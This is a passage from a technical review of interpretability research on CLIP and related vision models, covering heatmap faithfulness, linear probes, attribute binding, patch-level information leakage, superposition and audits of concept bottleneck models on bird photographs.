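| Grad-ECLIP | 0.137 | 89% |

(A negative value doesn't mean that a map is worse than chance. The test moves at most half of the pixels, so even in random order the image with deletions would keep more of the picture than the one with insertions.)

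Zhao and colleagues trace the weakness of Chefer's method on CLIP to sparse attention, meaning that a few patches receive nearly all of it. Their own method, Grad-ECLIP, loosens the attention weights:

H(i) = max(0, Σ w(c) λ(i) v(i, c)), summed over channels c

Here v(i, c) is the information available to the class token from patch i in the last layer, and w(c) is the derivative of the score with respect to channel c of what the class token receives. The factor λ(i) measures how well the patch matches the class token, from 0 to 1. Grad-ECLIP omits the step in ordinary attention that exaggerates the differences between these matches.

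For the same kind of model, the brightest point falls inside the object 47% of the time with one heatmap method and 89% with another. Some of DEAL's maps that fall on the background or a watermark may therefore be artefacts of Chefer's method. DEAL also trains and evaluates the model with the same heatmap method, so part of the improvement might disappear under a different one. However, the higher score in the insertion test suggests that DEAL changed more than how the maps look.

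The two studies don't match exactly. Zhao and colleagues used ViT-B/16, which has smaller patches than ViT-B/32, and they tested whole objects, not parts. Grad-CAM did poorly in their tests on a transformer, whereas Li and colleagues used it on ResNet-50. In Zhao's ResNet-50 examples, Grad-CAM and Grad-ECLIP highlight similar parts of the object, but Grad-CAM shows more noise in the background.

A map that outlines the object well isn't necessarily faithful. CLIPSurgery, which compares each patch's features with the text, covered objects more completely than Grad-ECLIP but was only about half as faithful. Grad-ECLIP's tidy maps also come from a slightly altered calculation that uses one attention head instead of CLIP's twelve. With all twelve heads, the maps included some of the surroundings, so the tidier version may hide context that CLIP uses.

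Zhao and colleagues also compared maps for phrases with maps for single words in 60 COCO images. The map for a phrase such as "young horse" was nearly the sum of the maps for its words, with a cosine similarity of 0.975. This probably reflects the text vectors more than how CLIP processes images, because a Grad-ECLIP map is proportional to the text vector before its negative values are set to zero. So if a prompt for a concept includes the class name, as in "zebra with stripes", the class name is likely to add its own map, and maps for different concepts will then overlap more.

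Heatmaps may still help people predict what CLIP will do. When 34 participants guessed which of two captions CLIP would score higher, they were right 67.6% of the time without maps and 80.0% with them. But the round with maps always came second, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

### Masking regions instead

Another approach is to hide part of the image and measure how much the score falls. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) introduces one such method, Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), which groups patches into regions and masks each region in turn. In the paper's examples, CCI's maps are coherent, unlike the scattered maps from other methods. This also holds for ViT-B/32 and a SigLIP model.

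*Beyond Mean Foils* (2026) points out that masking a region can lower the target's score but lower another class's score more. Comparing the target with the average of the other classes can miss this, because one class's score may fall far more than the rest. The paper therefore looks for the "worst foil", the class whose score falls most when the region is masked.

The same check would work for concepts. Suppose that masking a zebra's flank lowers the score for "stripes" by 0.02 and the score for "zebra" by 0.04. A heatmap for "stripes" would correctly highlight the flank, but the flank would affect the class score more than the concept score.

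### Probes that depend on the background

*Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) used heatmaps to examine linear probes on an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 rather than CLIP. The 148 concepts were objects such as cars and buildings. A CLIP concept score works much like a linear probe, with the text vector in place of the trained weights, so it could have faults similar to those of linear probes.

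They trained a normal probe for each concept with 50 pictures that contained it and 50 that didn't. They then collected pictures that the probe wrongly accepted and trained a second probe to separate these from other pictures without the concept. None of the second probe's training pictures contained the concept, but it still detected the concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the normal probe and 50% for guessing. It must have relied on things that tend to accompany the concept, such as roads in pictures of cars. The two probes' weights had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, which suggests that the normal probe relied on many of the same things.

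For a linear probe, there is an exact way to divide the output among positions:

φ(p) = b/P + Σ v(p, c) z(p, c), summed over channels c

Here z is the network's activation, v is the probe's weight, b is a constant and P is the number of positions. The values of φ add up exactly to the probe's output. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call the result a concept localization map. For "building", the map often highlighted an upper corner of the picture, perhaps because the corner indicates whether the photograph was taken outdoors. Accuracy alone wouldn't have revealed this, and it wasn't easy to see in their other visualisations.

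Two measurements confirm that the background matters. Only about 16% of the positive contributions fell on the object itself, although some of the objects were small. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with random ones, accuracy fell from 83% to 55%. The edited pictures may look unnatural, which could account for part of the drop. The accuracy of a probe trained to match the object's outline fell only from 63% to 59%, but it started much lower.

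These maps are better at exposing a bad probe than at showing that a probe is sound. A "building" detector that depends on an empty corner is clearly wrong. But even dividing the output exactly among image positions only shows which positions the probe uses, and the features at the right position can still carry information from elsewhere in the image.

### VIGOR and multimodal language models

*VIGOR* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) extends this kind of test to multimodal language models, which take images and text and produce text. Two of the three researchers also worked on DEAL. The benchmark has 1,000 images and 31,433 masks for 3,011 concepts, including colours, textures, parts and actions. About 18,000 masks come from existing datasets. Software proposed the rest, and three AI models voted on which to keep. People rated a sample of 500 of these decisions, and 83% of their ratings were positive.

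Chen and colleagues tested 26 open models with 1 to 38 billion parameters, so the results don't cover the largest commercial systems. Each model received an image and a caption that mentioned the annotated concepts. For each concept, the researchers averaged the attention from its word in the caption to each part of the image, and compared the resulting map with the mask. Their main measure, average precision (AP), is high when the map ranks pixels inside the mask above those outside. For the best model, the map's brightest point fell inside the mask 38.7% of the time, compared with 5.7% for random maps. The table gives AP for InternVL3.5-14B, which had the highest overall AP.

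| Concepts | Random map | Attention | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and edges | 4.0 | 39.2 | 16.4 |
| Textures, materials and shapes | 1.9 | 17.7 | 7.9 |
| Objects and parts | 5.0 | 36.9 | 21.0 |
| Actions and relations | 17.7 | 34.2 | 22.3 |
| All | 5.8 | 31.2 | 17.1 |

Textures, materials and shapes, including "striped", have the lowest AP. But their masks are also small, so a random map scores low on them too. Actions and relations do worst relative to chance, with an AP only about twice that of a random map.

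The results here also depend on the heatmap method. Chen and colleagues chose attention because it agreed best with the masks. Using Grad-CAM instead roughly halves the leading model's score and changes the ranking. Qwen3-VL-2B has the highest AP with Grad-CAM but ranks 18th with attention. For colours and edges, attention may have an unfair advantage because many of those masks began as attention maps from other multimodal models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model can attend to a region without using it.

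Among 16 models, those with higher AP tended to do better on hallucination tests (a correlation of 0.70), which is some evidence that the measure captures something useful. However, three methods that train models to state objects' locations in their answers raised AP by only 0.2 points each, so such training evidently does little to change a model's attention.

The results don't transfer directly to CLIP. CLIP compresses the image into one vector before comparing it with the text, whereas in these models each caption word can draw on particular parts of the image. VIGOR also supplies the concept in the caption and uses only concepts that the annotators judged visible, so it doesn't test where a model attends when a caption mentions, for example, stripes that aren't in the picture.

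## Probing experiments: what image embeddings and patch features contain

When CLIP matches an image of an orange square and a blue triangle to a caption with the colours swapped, the image vector may lack the information about which colour belongs to which shape, or it may contain that information in a form that the comparison with text misses. Linear probes can help distinguish these cases because they predict the pairing from the image vector alone.

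### Colours and objects in a single vector

Koishigarina and colleagues trained a separate probe for each object. They trained the "cube" probe, for instance, to predict the cube's colour from CLIP's vector for a scene with a cube and one other object. They trained other probes on the vectors of captions such as "blue cylinder and red cube".

The scenes came from three computer-generated datasets. CLEVR has cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, and PUG:SPAR has pairs of animals. In PUG:SPAR, the left animal is always blue or covered in grass and the right one is always red or made of stone, so a probe could infer the attribute from the animal's position. The researchers therefore made a third dataset, PUG:SPARE, in which position doesn't predict the attribute. Each coloured object in the test scenes had appeared in training, but the pairings were new.

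The table compares the probes with CLIP's choice between the right caption and the swapped one. The last column gives results for a corrected version of CLIP, explained below.

| Test scenes | Image probe | Text probe | CLIP's matching | Matching after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 96% | 100% | 58% | 95% |
| PUG:SPAR | 99% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| PUG:SPARE | 95% | 100% | 50% | 94% |

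The probes have nearly perfect accuracy, while CLIP's matching is close to the 50% expected from guessing. The information is evidently in both the image and text embeddings, but CLIP's comparison fails to use it.

Koishigarina and colleagues compare the CLEVR probes with a guessing rate of 12%, which makes the task look harder than it is. A probe that detected only which colours were in the scene could reach about 56% accuracy by picking one of them at random, slightly more than half because the two objects sometimes have the same colour. The image probe's 96% accuracy is still far above that.

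As a control, they trained new encoders to list the colours in a scene without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text. Probes on CLIP scored higher, which suggests that CLIP learned something about binding. But 85% is still well above 56%, so a text encoder can retain much binding information that its training task didn't require.

As the number of objects in a scene rose from two to ten, the accuracy of probes on the image vector fell from about 90% to about 60%, while the text probes stayed above 80%. The test also gets stricter as objects are added, because if a scene has several cubes, a probe must predict all their colours correctly.

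Another experiment used a task from research on human vision. Each image contained many green spheres and red cubes, and a probe had to detect whether there was also a single red sphere. Accuracy stayed above 80% for up to 35 objects, while CLIP's matching with captions remained at chance. In principle, the probe could succeed using a vector that encodes only counts, without binding, because a red sphere makes the red objects outnumber the cubes by one. But those counts would have to be very precise, so binding is the more plausible explanation.

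### A linear correction of the text vectors

If both vectors contain the information, a simple change to the comparison might recover it. Koishigarina and colleagues kept both encoders fixed and multiplied every text vector v by one learned matrix A before comparing it with the image vector u:

new score = u · (A v)

They call the method LABCLIP (Linear Attribute Binding CLIP). The matrix starts as the identity, which leaves the text vectors unchanged. Training then raises the scores of true pairs and lowers the scores of wrong pairs, including those whose captions have swapped attributes. This brought matching almost to the level of the probes, as the last column of the table shows.

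The correction also made image and text vectors encode binding more similarly. The cosine similarity between image-probe and text-probe weights rose from 0.09–0.20 to 0.65–0.78.

The gains on photographs were smaller. The next table compares a ViT-B/32 model that uses a matrix trained on COCO to NegCLIP, which retrains the whole model with swapped captions.

| Test | CLIP | LABCLIP | LABCLIP without swapped captions | NegCLIP |
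|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes (ARO VG-A) | 63% | 69% | 64% | 71% |
| Relations (ARO VG-R) | 63% | 82% | 59% | 81% |
| Swapped words (SugarCrepe) | 62% | 74% | 69% | 75% |
| Finding the right COCO item first | 30% | 41% | 41% | 41% |

LABCLIP nearly matches NegCLIP on these tests while training 262,000 parameters instead of 151 million. On the COCO retrieval test, training without swapped captions helped just as much, so that gain probably comes from adapting to COCO's caption style rather than from better binding. The same is probably true of more than half of the gain on SugarCrepe.

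The correction also lowers zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 56% to 46%, or to 51% with a matrix trained on the web dataset CC3M. The image vectors don't change, so a system could keep the original text vectors for ordinary classification and use the corrected ones only for captions with several objects.

LABCLIP failed more seriously when the researchers kept some coloured objects, such as brown cubes, out of training. It was right only 1.29% of the time, and a fully fine-tuned CLIP was right 0.25% of the time. When the researchers reshuffled the same data so that every coloured object appeared in training, LABCLIP reached 94.3%. The matrix had apparently learned to match each coloured object separately, without a general rule for combining a colour with a shape.

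### Scene vectors as sums of object vectors

Uselis and colleagues looked for the reason in the structure of the vectors. Their first hypothesis was that the vector f(x) of a two-object scene x is roughly the sum of one vector per object:

f(x) ≈ u(red square) + u(blue triangle)

They estimated u(red square) by averaging the vectors of all scenes that contain a red square, and did the same for every other object. They then measured how well the sums reproduce the real scene vectors:

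R² = 1 − Σ ‖f(x) − u₁ − u₂‖² / Σ ‖f(x) − f̄‖²

u₁ and u₂ are the vectors of the scene's two objects, f̄ is the average scene vector, and the sums run over all scenes. An R² of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means adding the object vectors does no better than always using the average. In the second column of figures, each object can have a different vector depending on whether it comes first or second in the scene's description.

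| Encoder and scenes | R², one vector per object | R², depending on order |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP text | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| CLIP image, PUG:SPARE | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| CLIP image, CLEVR | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| CLIP image, flat shapes | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Untrained text encoder | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Untrained image encoder, PUG:SPARE | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Sums of object vectors account for most of the variation in CLIP's scene vectors. This explains why linear probes succeed, since a probe only has to detect whether a particular object vector is in the sum.

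The sums also allow scenes to be edited by arithmetic. Uselis and colleagues took the vector of a CLEVR scene, subtracted one object's vector and added another's. The nearest real scene was then the intended one in almost every case. But when the two objects in the scene shared a colour or shape, this happened only 38% of the time, presumably because the contributions of similar objects, such as two red ones, overlap and are hard to separate.

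They then tested whether the object vectors are sums of concept vectors, as in u(red square) ≈ u(red) + u(square). These sums gave an R² of 0.83 for text scenes but only 0.30 for images. Letting the concept vectors depend on object order raised the R² for images to 0.71, but the sum is then no longer a pure bag of concepts, because it depends on whether the first or second object is red.

After the researchers subtracted the concept vectors from CLIP's image vectors, a probe's accuracy at recognising single concepts fell from 94% to 5%, while its accuracy at recognising whole objects fell only from 96% to 85%. Subtracting the object vectors reduced both to 2% or less. So most of what distinguishes a red square from other combinations lies in a small component specific to that combination.

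Most of this evidence comes from coloured shapes and animals, but one test used stripes. An image generator drew 625 product photographs, each showing two objects out of five kinds (such as a mug and a chair) with one of five patterns, including stripes. The image nearest to the sum of the two object vectors was the right one 54% of the time, so the additive structure holds to some degree for more natural pictures. As with the coloured shapes, though, every pattern occurred on every object, so no object was typically striped in the way a zebra is.

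### A rule that doesn't reach new objects

Uselis and colleagues trained small neural networks to imitate CLIP in order to find out whether CLIP builds object vectors by a general rule. Each network received only the names of the concepts in a scene, such as red, square, blue and triangle, and had to predict CLIP's vector for that scene. They kept some objects out of training and tested the network on scenes containing only those objects. They then applied probes trained on CLIP's real vectors to the predicted vectors.

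If CLIP combined "red" and "square" by a simple rule, the network should have been able to learn that rule from other colours and shapes. The predicted vectors contained the right single concepts in 97% of cases for the image encoder and 100% for the text encoder, but the right combinations in only 17% and 21%. These were the best results across many network sizes and amounts of training data. Two kinds of model based on decision trees did no better.

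Uselis and colleagues conclude that CLIP's rule for combining concepts is so irregular that it amounts to memorising objects one by one. They suggest that this is why matching fails. If each encoder has its own irregular rule, nothing ensures that their embeddings match for an object that was rare or absent in training. This would also explain LABCLIP's failure on brown cubes.

However, the link to CLIP's matching errors is an inference. DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, did even worse on the imitation test (10%), so learning from captions can't fully explain the irregularity. The datasets are also small. CLEVR has only 24 possible coloured objects, which may be too few to reveal a rule even if there is one.

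The high score for single concepts is encouraging for concept scores because it suggests that the image vector encodes "red" in much the same way on objects the imitating network never saw. But the colours were again unrelated to the shapes, and the result measures what a trained probe can extract, which may differ from CLIP's own score for the word "red".

### Adding and multiplying concepts

A small example shows why addition can't bind. Suppose that the concepts have these vectors:

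red = (1, 2), blue = (3, 1), square = (2, 1), triangle = (1, 4)

If the vectors are added, a red square and a blue triangle give (7, 8), and so do a blue square and a red triangle, because both sums contain the same four vectors. This means no probe or text vector could be used to distinguish the two scenes.

Multiplying each object's color and shape vectors entry by entry before adding the objects together gives the two scenes different sums. The red square is (2, 2) and the blue triangle is (3, 4), which add to (5, 6). The blue square is (6, 1) and the red triangle is (1, 8), which add to (7, 9). The rule also works for new combinations. If a model has learned green = (2, 3) from green triangles, it can compute (4, 3) for a green square without having seen one.

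Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of transformers from scratch to test whether a model with CLIP's design can learn such a rule. They defined objects by two or three concepts with up to 50 values each, and varied the share of possible objects that appeared in training. Every test object was new, and the model had to match each scene to the objects in it rather than to ones with swapped concepts.

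With enough variety, the models succeeded almost perfectly. They needed to see about half of the possible objects when there were 400, and about 30% when there were 2,500 or more. In the largest setting, with 125,000 objects, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share of objects seen rose from 30% to 40%. Small networks could imitate these models well, but not CLIP.

The researchers then compared formulas for predicting the scene vectors. A purely additive one recovered single concepts but failed on objects. The most successful formula was

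f(x) ≈ sum of the four concept vectors + v₁(red) ⊙ v₁(square) ⊙ v₂(blue) ⊙ v₂(triangle)

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and v₁ and v₂ are separate sets of vectors for the first and second object. Across about 500 trained models, those that did better on new objects were also the ones that this formula described better. For CLIP and DINOv2, the formula recovered concepts, but its accuracy on objects was close to zero.

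Comparing two single vectors by cosine similarity doesn't in itself prevent binding, contrary to the argument in *Is CLIP ideal?*. But the experiments that showed this used much easier conditions than CLIP's training. The main experiments replaced images with lists of symbols that stated each object's properties, although models trained on pixels gave similar results. Training also included wrong answers with swapped attributes, which rewarded binding directly. Web captions seldom reward binding, because they mention few attributes per object.

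### Information shared between patches

The probes so far used one vector for the whole image. A vision transformer also produces a vector for each patch, and many explanation methods assume that this vector describes what the patch shows.

*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) describes a probe that predicts from the vectors of two patches whether the patches belong to the same object. The baseline of always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The largest DINO models beat it by more than 16 percentage points. CLIP also clearly beat it, but by less, while MAE, a model trained to fill in hidden parts of images, did poorly.

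*Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) finds that the signal that two patches belong to the same object weakens steadily as the patches get further apart, even when the object's size stays the same. The signal levels off above zero, so distance doesn't fully explain it. But the probe partly detects that the patches are close together, so its success doesn't necessarily mean that the patches contain a label for their object.

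Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, asked how much the patches on one part of an object reveal about its other parts. A classifier using features from the DINOv3 encoder could predict the attributes of a bird's head almost as well from the patches on its wing as from those on its head. They call this problem metonymy, after the figure of speech in which one thing stands for another closely connected with it.

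Their measure is part specificity. For a part g, such as the head, it is

PS(g) = mAP(features from g) − mAP(features from other parts)

where mAP (mean average precision) measures how well a classifier ranks images that have an attribute of g above images that don't. If head features predict head attributes with an mAP of 0.400 and features from other parts manage 0.375, the specificity is 0.025. The final score is the average over all parts.

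A low score has two possible causes. The encoder may have copied information from the head into the wing patches, which is a form of leakage. Or the wing may really be informative about the head, since birds with red wings may tend to have red heads. To separate these, Aniraj and colleagues computed the features in two ways:

- In late masking, the encoder processes the whole image, and the researchers then average the patch vectors that lie on the wing. By that stage, every patch has exchanged information with all the others.
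- In early masking, they block attention between parts in every layer, so the vector for the wing depends only on wing pixels.

Real correlations between parts affect both versions, but copying affects only late masking. The gap between the two scores therefore indicates the amount of leakage. The nine encoders tested include CLIP ViT-B/16. The table shows the results for bird photographs (CUB) and celebrity faces (CelebA).

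| Encoder | Birds, late | Birds, early | Faces, late | Faces, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| CLIPpy | 0.027 | 0.057 | 0.037 | 0.261 |
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| DINOv1 | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.260 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

For CLIP, early masking makes the features about two and a half times as specific on birds and nearly seven times as specific on faces. The gap is larger for faces because their attributes are less correlated. Wearing a hat is a poor predictor of smiling, whereas the colours of a bird's head and wings are often correlated. CLIPpy, a version of CLIP designed to keep features local, is hardly better than the original. The DINO models leak about as much as CLIP despite training without captions, so captions can't be the only cause of the leakage.

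Early masking is an imperfect reference point. These encoders were never trained with blocked attention, so blocking it may change their features in other ways. The outlines of the parts also come from a model that has processed the whole image, so a mask's shape could itself reveal something about the rest of the image.

Because of this leakage, a heatmap for "red head" that falls exactly on a bird's head doesn't prove that the score depends only on the head. But leakage can't fully explain concept hallucination. If a zebra's stripes are outside the frame, there are no striped patches to copy from. The model can only infer the stripes from the rest of the animal, and early masking wouldn't prevent that.

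### Processing each part separately

Aniraj and colleagues also built a model with early masking built into its design. Its first stage divides the object into parts. The second stage processes each part in isolation and predicts the attributes, relying mainly on the highest-scoring part for each attribute. The second-stage masks are either on or off, but during training the researchers calculate the gradients as if the masks were gradual. This lets the model learn that enlarging a mask would help.

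Compared with a one-stage model, specificity rose from 0.035 to 0.056 on birds and from 0.017 to 0.167 on faces. On chest X-rays, the region most predictive of a finding overlapped at least partly with the area that radiologists had outlined 76% of the time, up from 58%. With gradual masks, which let a little information through, the overlap rate was only 28%, so the model seems able to exploit even slight leakage. These models used DINOv3 and an encoder specialised in X-rays, so the results show that the design works but don't measure its effect on CLIP.

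The isolated features were less accurate on all three datasets. Mean average precision fell from 72.0 to 63.5 on faces and from 34.7 to 34.2 on birds, and the AUC on X-rays fell from 0.876 to 0.810. The model also processes fewer than half as many images per second. Adding the two stages' predictions together more than recovered the lost accuracy, and Aniraj and colleagues conclude that users needn't choose between accuracy and interpretability. But the combined prediction includes the leaky first stage again, so it no longer guarantees that an attribute's score comes from the right part.

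### Superposition and co-occurrence as causes

One proposed cause of concept entanglement is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons or independent directions, so several concepts have to share them. The other is learned co-occurrence, in which the model associates concepts because they appear together in the training data.

Superposition and co-occurrence predict different mixtures of concepts. Superposition can join unrelated concepts, such as pink and square. Co-occurrence should join concepts that often appear together in the training data, such as stripes and zebras or long necks and giraffes, and these associations should weaken if the data changes.

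*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* argues for superposition in CLIP ViT-L/14. The paper records the activations of 24,576 neurons on 500 simple images of shapes in various colours and positions, then counts the features in the 30 images that activate each neuron most. Some neurons respond to several features. One in layer 16, for example, responds to circles, squares and the colour pink.

The authors then try to connect this sharing to errors. They calculate a superposition score for each pair of features and find that pairs with higher scores lie closer together in CLIP's output and are easier to confuse. They call the correlation weak and say a more direct causal link has yet to be established.

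The superposition score adds up how strongly the selected neurons prefer either feature, so it measures how common the two features are among those neurons, not whether any neuron responds to both. If half of the neurons responded only to red and the other half only to circles, red and circle would get the same score as if every neuron responded equally to both.

A model can still separate concepts when individual neurons respond to several of them. A probe combines hundreds of numbers, so it can distinguish red from square even if no single neuron does, and the probes' success on CLEVR shows that this is possible in CLIP.

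The training experiments suggest that co-occurrence and captions are a more important cause than a shortage of directions. In Gurung and colleagues' digit models, better captions helped a great deal, while a larger embedding alone made almost no difference. The larger embedding should have helped if a shortage of directions were the main obstacle. The causes may also work together, since a network short of directions loses least by merging concepts that nearly always co-occur.

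### Concept regions from layer to layer

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, measured how much the regions that different concepts occupy overlap in each layer. They took 1,000 concepts from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with labelled regions, and used 50 images of each concept to fit a simple shape called a capsule. A capsule contains all vectors within a certain angle of a central direction and within a certain range of lengths. They then tested it on 50 new images with the concept and an equal number without it:

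Dis = ρ⁺ / (ρ⁺ + ρ⁻)

Here ρ⁺ is the share of images with the concept that fall inside the capsule, and ρ⁻ is the same share for images without the concept. A score of 1 means the capsule contains only images with the concept, and 0.5 means both kinds fall inside it at the same rate.

Averaged over all layers, the score was 0.55 for CLIP ViT-B/32 and 0.53 for ViT-L/14. For ViT-B/32, a typical capsule contained 94% of the new images with the concept. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that it also contained 77% of those without it. In several of the image encoders tested, the score stayed low through most layers and rose markedly near the end. When the researchers trained a CLIP model from scratch, the capsules in its last layer became much narrower during training, while those in the earlier layers they tracked mostly widened.

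The large overlap is weak evidence of superposition. Each capsule has to include the most unusual image in its sample, so it fits very loosely, and two capsules can overlap heavily even when a probe could separate the concepts. The photographs also contain many things besides the concept in question. In the training experiment, "zebra", "grazing", "field" and "enclosure" were among the concepts whose directions shifted most in the last layer, perhaps because they label many of the same photographs.

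The result for "stripes" is more suggestive. In layer 12 of ViT-B/32, the vectors of images labelled "stripes" fall into two groups at different angles from the central direction. If one group were striped animals and the other striped clothes, that would clearly suggest that CLIP represents stripes differently depending on the class. Tang and colleagues don't say which images are in each group, so the split could also reflect something else, such as the difference between close-ups and wider views.

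### Why a successful probe doesn't show use

A probe shows that information can be extracted from a vector, but not that the model uses it. Training can give a probe any weights that work, while CLIP's concept score always uses the text vector.

Suppose the text "striped" has the vector (1, 0), an image of a zebra with visible stripes has (0.8, 0.6), and an image of one with hidden stripes has (0.8, −0.6). Both images score 0.8 for "striped". A probe that uses only the second number would separate them perfectly, although that number has no effect on CLIP's score. A probe can therefore detect an attribute almost perfectly even when CLIP's image-text matching for that attribute is at chance.

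A network can also contain information that it never learned to extract. In Uselis and colleagues' experiments, a probe on an image encoder with random weights recognised the objects in 71% of scenes, compared with 96% for CLIP. An untrained network preserves some of the information in an image, and the probe learns to decode part of it. What CLIP learned should therefore be measured by its advantage over an untrained encoder, which is much smaller than its advantage over guessing.

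The probe may also have learned something other than the concept it is named after. If most of its training pictures of stripes show zebras, it can succeed by detecting zebras, as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' probes relied on backgrounds. The datasets of coloured shapes rule this out because their colours and shapes vary independently.

Testing whether a model uses information requires changing that information and checking whether the model's output changes. Uselis and colleagues removed concept and object components from the vectors, but they measured the effect on new probes, not on how CLIP matches images with captions. LABCLIP changes the matching itself, and its success shows that a modified CLIP can use the binding information. The original model's near-chance results show that it makes little use of that information.

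## Audits of concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models classify an image using only its concept scores. If the score for "curved beak" depends on the beak itself, users can check the reason for a prediction against the photograph and correct the score when it's wrong. But if the model infers the curved beak from the species, the explanation is circular, and correcting the score can make a right prediction wrong.

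### A prediction and a correction

Suppose a classifier has to distinguish ibises from egrets. Both can be white wading birds, but an ibis has a curved beak. In this invented example, the last layer of the model adds up two concept scores between 0 and 1:

ibis = 3 × (curved beak) + 1 × (white wings)

egret = 2 × (white wings)

One photograph shows an ibis from the front, so the curve of its beak isn't visible. The model recognises the bird from its red face and legs. Every ibis in the training data had the label "curved beak", so the model gives that concept a score of 0.9. It gives white wings a score of 1. The totals are 3.7 for ibis and 2 for egret, so the model correctly predicts ibis, but its explanation shows the curved beak as the main reason.

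A user who inspects the photograph sees no curve and changes the score from 0.9 to 0. The total for ibis drops to 1 while egret stays at 2, so the model now wrongly predicts egret, even though the user was right about the picture. The error comes from the weight of 3, which the last layer learned from scores that were high for every ibis, whether or not the beak was visible. The layer therefore uses the "curved beak" score as a label for ibis. If the scores had followed visible beaks, some ibises would have had low ones in training, and the layer would have learned to rely on this concept less.

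Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) make the argument about corrections in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. They tested whether a concept score responds to the evidence a person would inspect, which corrections depend on, but they didn't test corrections themselves. They audited networks trained on labelled bird photographs, not CLIP.

### What the bird annotations can support

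In CUB, the usual benchmark for these models, one person labelled the attributes in each photograph. Most researchers use a processed version with 112 concepts, in which a majority vote decides which concepts a species has, and every photograph of the species gets the same labels. With these class-level labels, a model can reach 100% concept accuracy by recognising the species and outputting the concepts assigned to it, without examining the parts of the bird they describe.

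The class-level labels match the annotations of individual photographs about 82% of the time, and 84% where the annotators were most certain. In roughly two thirds of the disagreements, the annotator saw a feature that the vote had removed, perhaps because only the males have it. In the rest, the species normally has the feature but the annotator didn't mark it in that photograph.

A model that reported exactly what the annotators saw would therefore be 82% accurate on class-level labels. The two published designs that Saralajew and colleagues audited reach about 95%, which the researchers take as a sign that the models use cues to the species. The models could also have gained some accuracy by correcting the annotators' mistakes. When the researchers trained the same designs on the individual annotations, the models agreed with those annotations 80% of the time and with the class-level labels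 84% of the time. The models had apparently averaged out some errors, but 84% is still well below 95%.

The researchers also trained ordinary classifiers to predict the species from the individual annotations, without the photograph. The best was right 37.5% of the time, while the standard concept bottleneck model reached 72.6% with class-level labels, and a variant called the concept embedding model reached 76.9%.

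A model that relied only on the concepts could score above 37.5%, because the annotations contain errors and a yes-or-no label can't record that a wing is slightly yellow. An ornithologist labeling the same 112 concepts would probably provide much more information. But the gap is large enough to question where the rest of the accuracy comes from.

### Sources of the extra accuracy

Some of the information that the concept embedding model uses bypasses its concept scores. The model represents each concept by a vector but shows users only one number for it. A linear classifier that received only those numbers correctly identified 69.7% of the birds, 7 percentage points fewer than the full model. When the model was trained on individual annotations, the gap was 15 points. A classifier trained on the vectors came within 2 points of the full model in both cases, so the missing information was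 in the vectors, which users can't see.

The concept scores themselves also contain information about the species. To trace it, Saralajew and colleagues built a series of models that score each concept by its best match anywhere in the image:

s(i) = max over positions p of cos(z(i, p), v(i))

The feature z(i, p) is what the network computes for concept i at position p, and v(i) is a learned vector for that concept. The models were trained on class-level concept labels and frozen, and then tested on how well a linear classifier could identify the species from the scores. The main variable was how much of the image each feature could draw on, which a network called a BagNet limits to a small square.

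| Network | Area behind each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| BagNet-33, also trained on species | 33 × 33 pixels | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Switching from ResNet-50 to BagNet-33 lowered concept accuracy by 5 points but species accuracy by 29 points. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ResNet's scores came from outside a local patch. They acknowledge that switching networks may change more than the patch size. Small patches also exclude legitimate evidence, such as the shape of a wing.

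The paper points out that 43% is close to the 37.5% that the annotations support. The match is less close than it appears, because the 37.5% comes from individual annotations and the 43% from a model trained on class-level labels. The same local model reached only 25% when trained on individual annotations.

The last row is easier to interpret because the network stays the same. Training on species labels as well made the scores 12 points better at identifying species but 20 points worse at predicting the concepts they're named after.

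### The head as a proxy for other parts

Each score in the local models comes from one known patch, and CUB marks the position of each body part, so it is possible to check whether the patch for "yellow wing" is on the wing. The table shows how often BagNet-33's best-matching patch was within about 34 pixels of the right part in a 224-pixel-wide image.

| Part named by the concept | Trained on class-level labels | Trained on individual annotations |
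|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

When trained on class-level labels, the model located body, wing and tail concepts mostly on the head. The species determines every class-level label, and the head is a good guide to the species, so the model could learn the labels efficiently this way. Training on individual annotations reduced this tendency but did not eliminate it. A stricter test required the patch to be closer to the named part than to another part that the same description could apply to (for example, closer to the back than to the wing). The model trained on individual annotations passed 57% of the time, compared with 52% for the model trained on class-level labels and 50% for guessing.

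Blurring parts of the bird led to the same conclusion. For the local model trained on class-level labels, blurring the head lowered the scores for head concepts by 0.755 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. Blurring any other part lowered the scores for that part's concepts by only 0.135.

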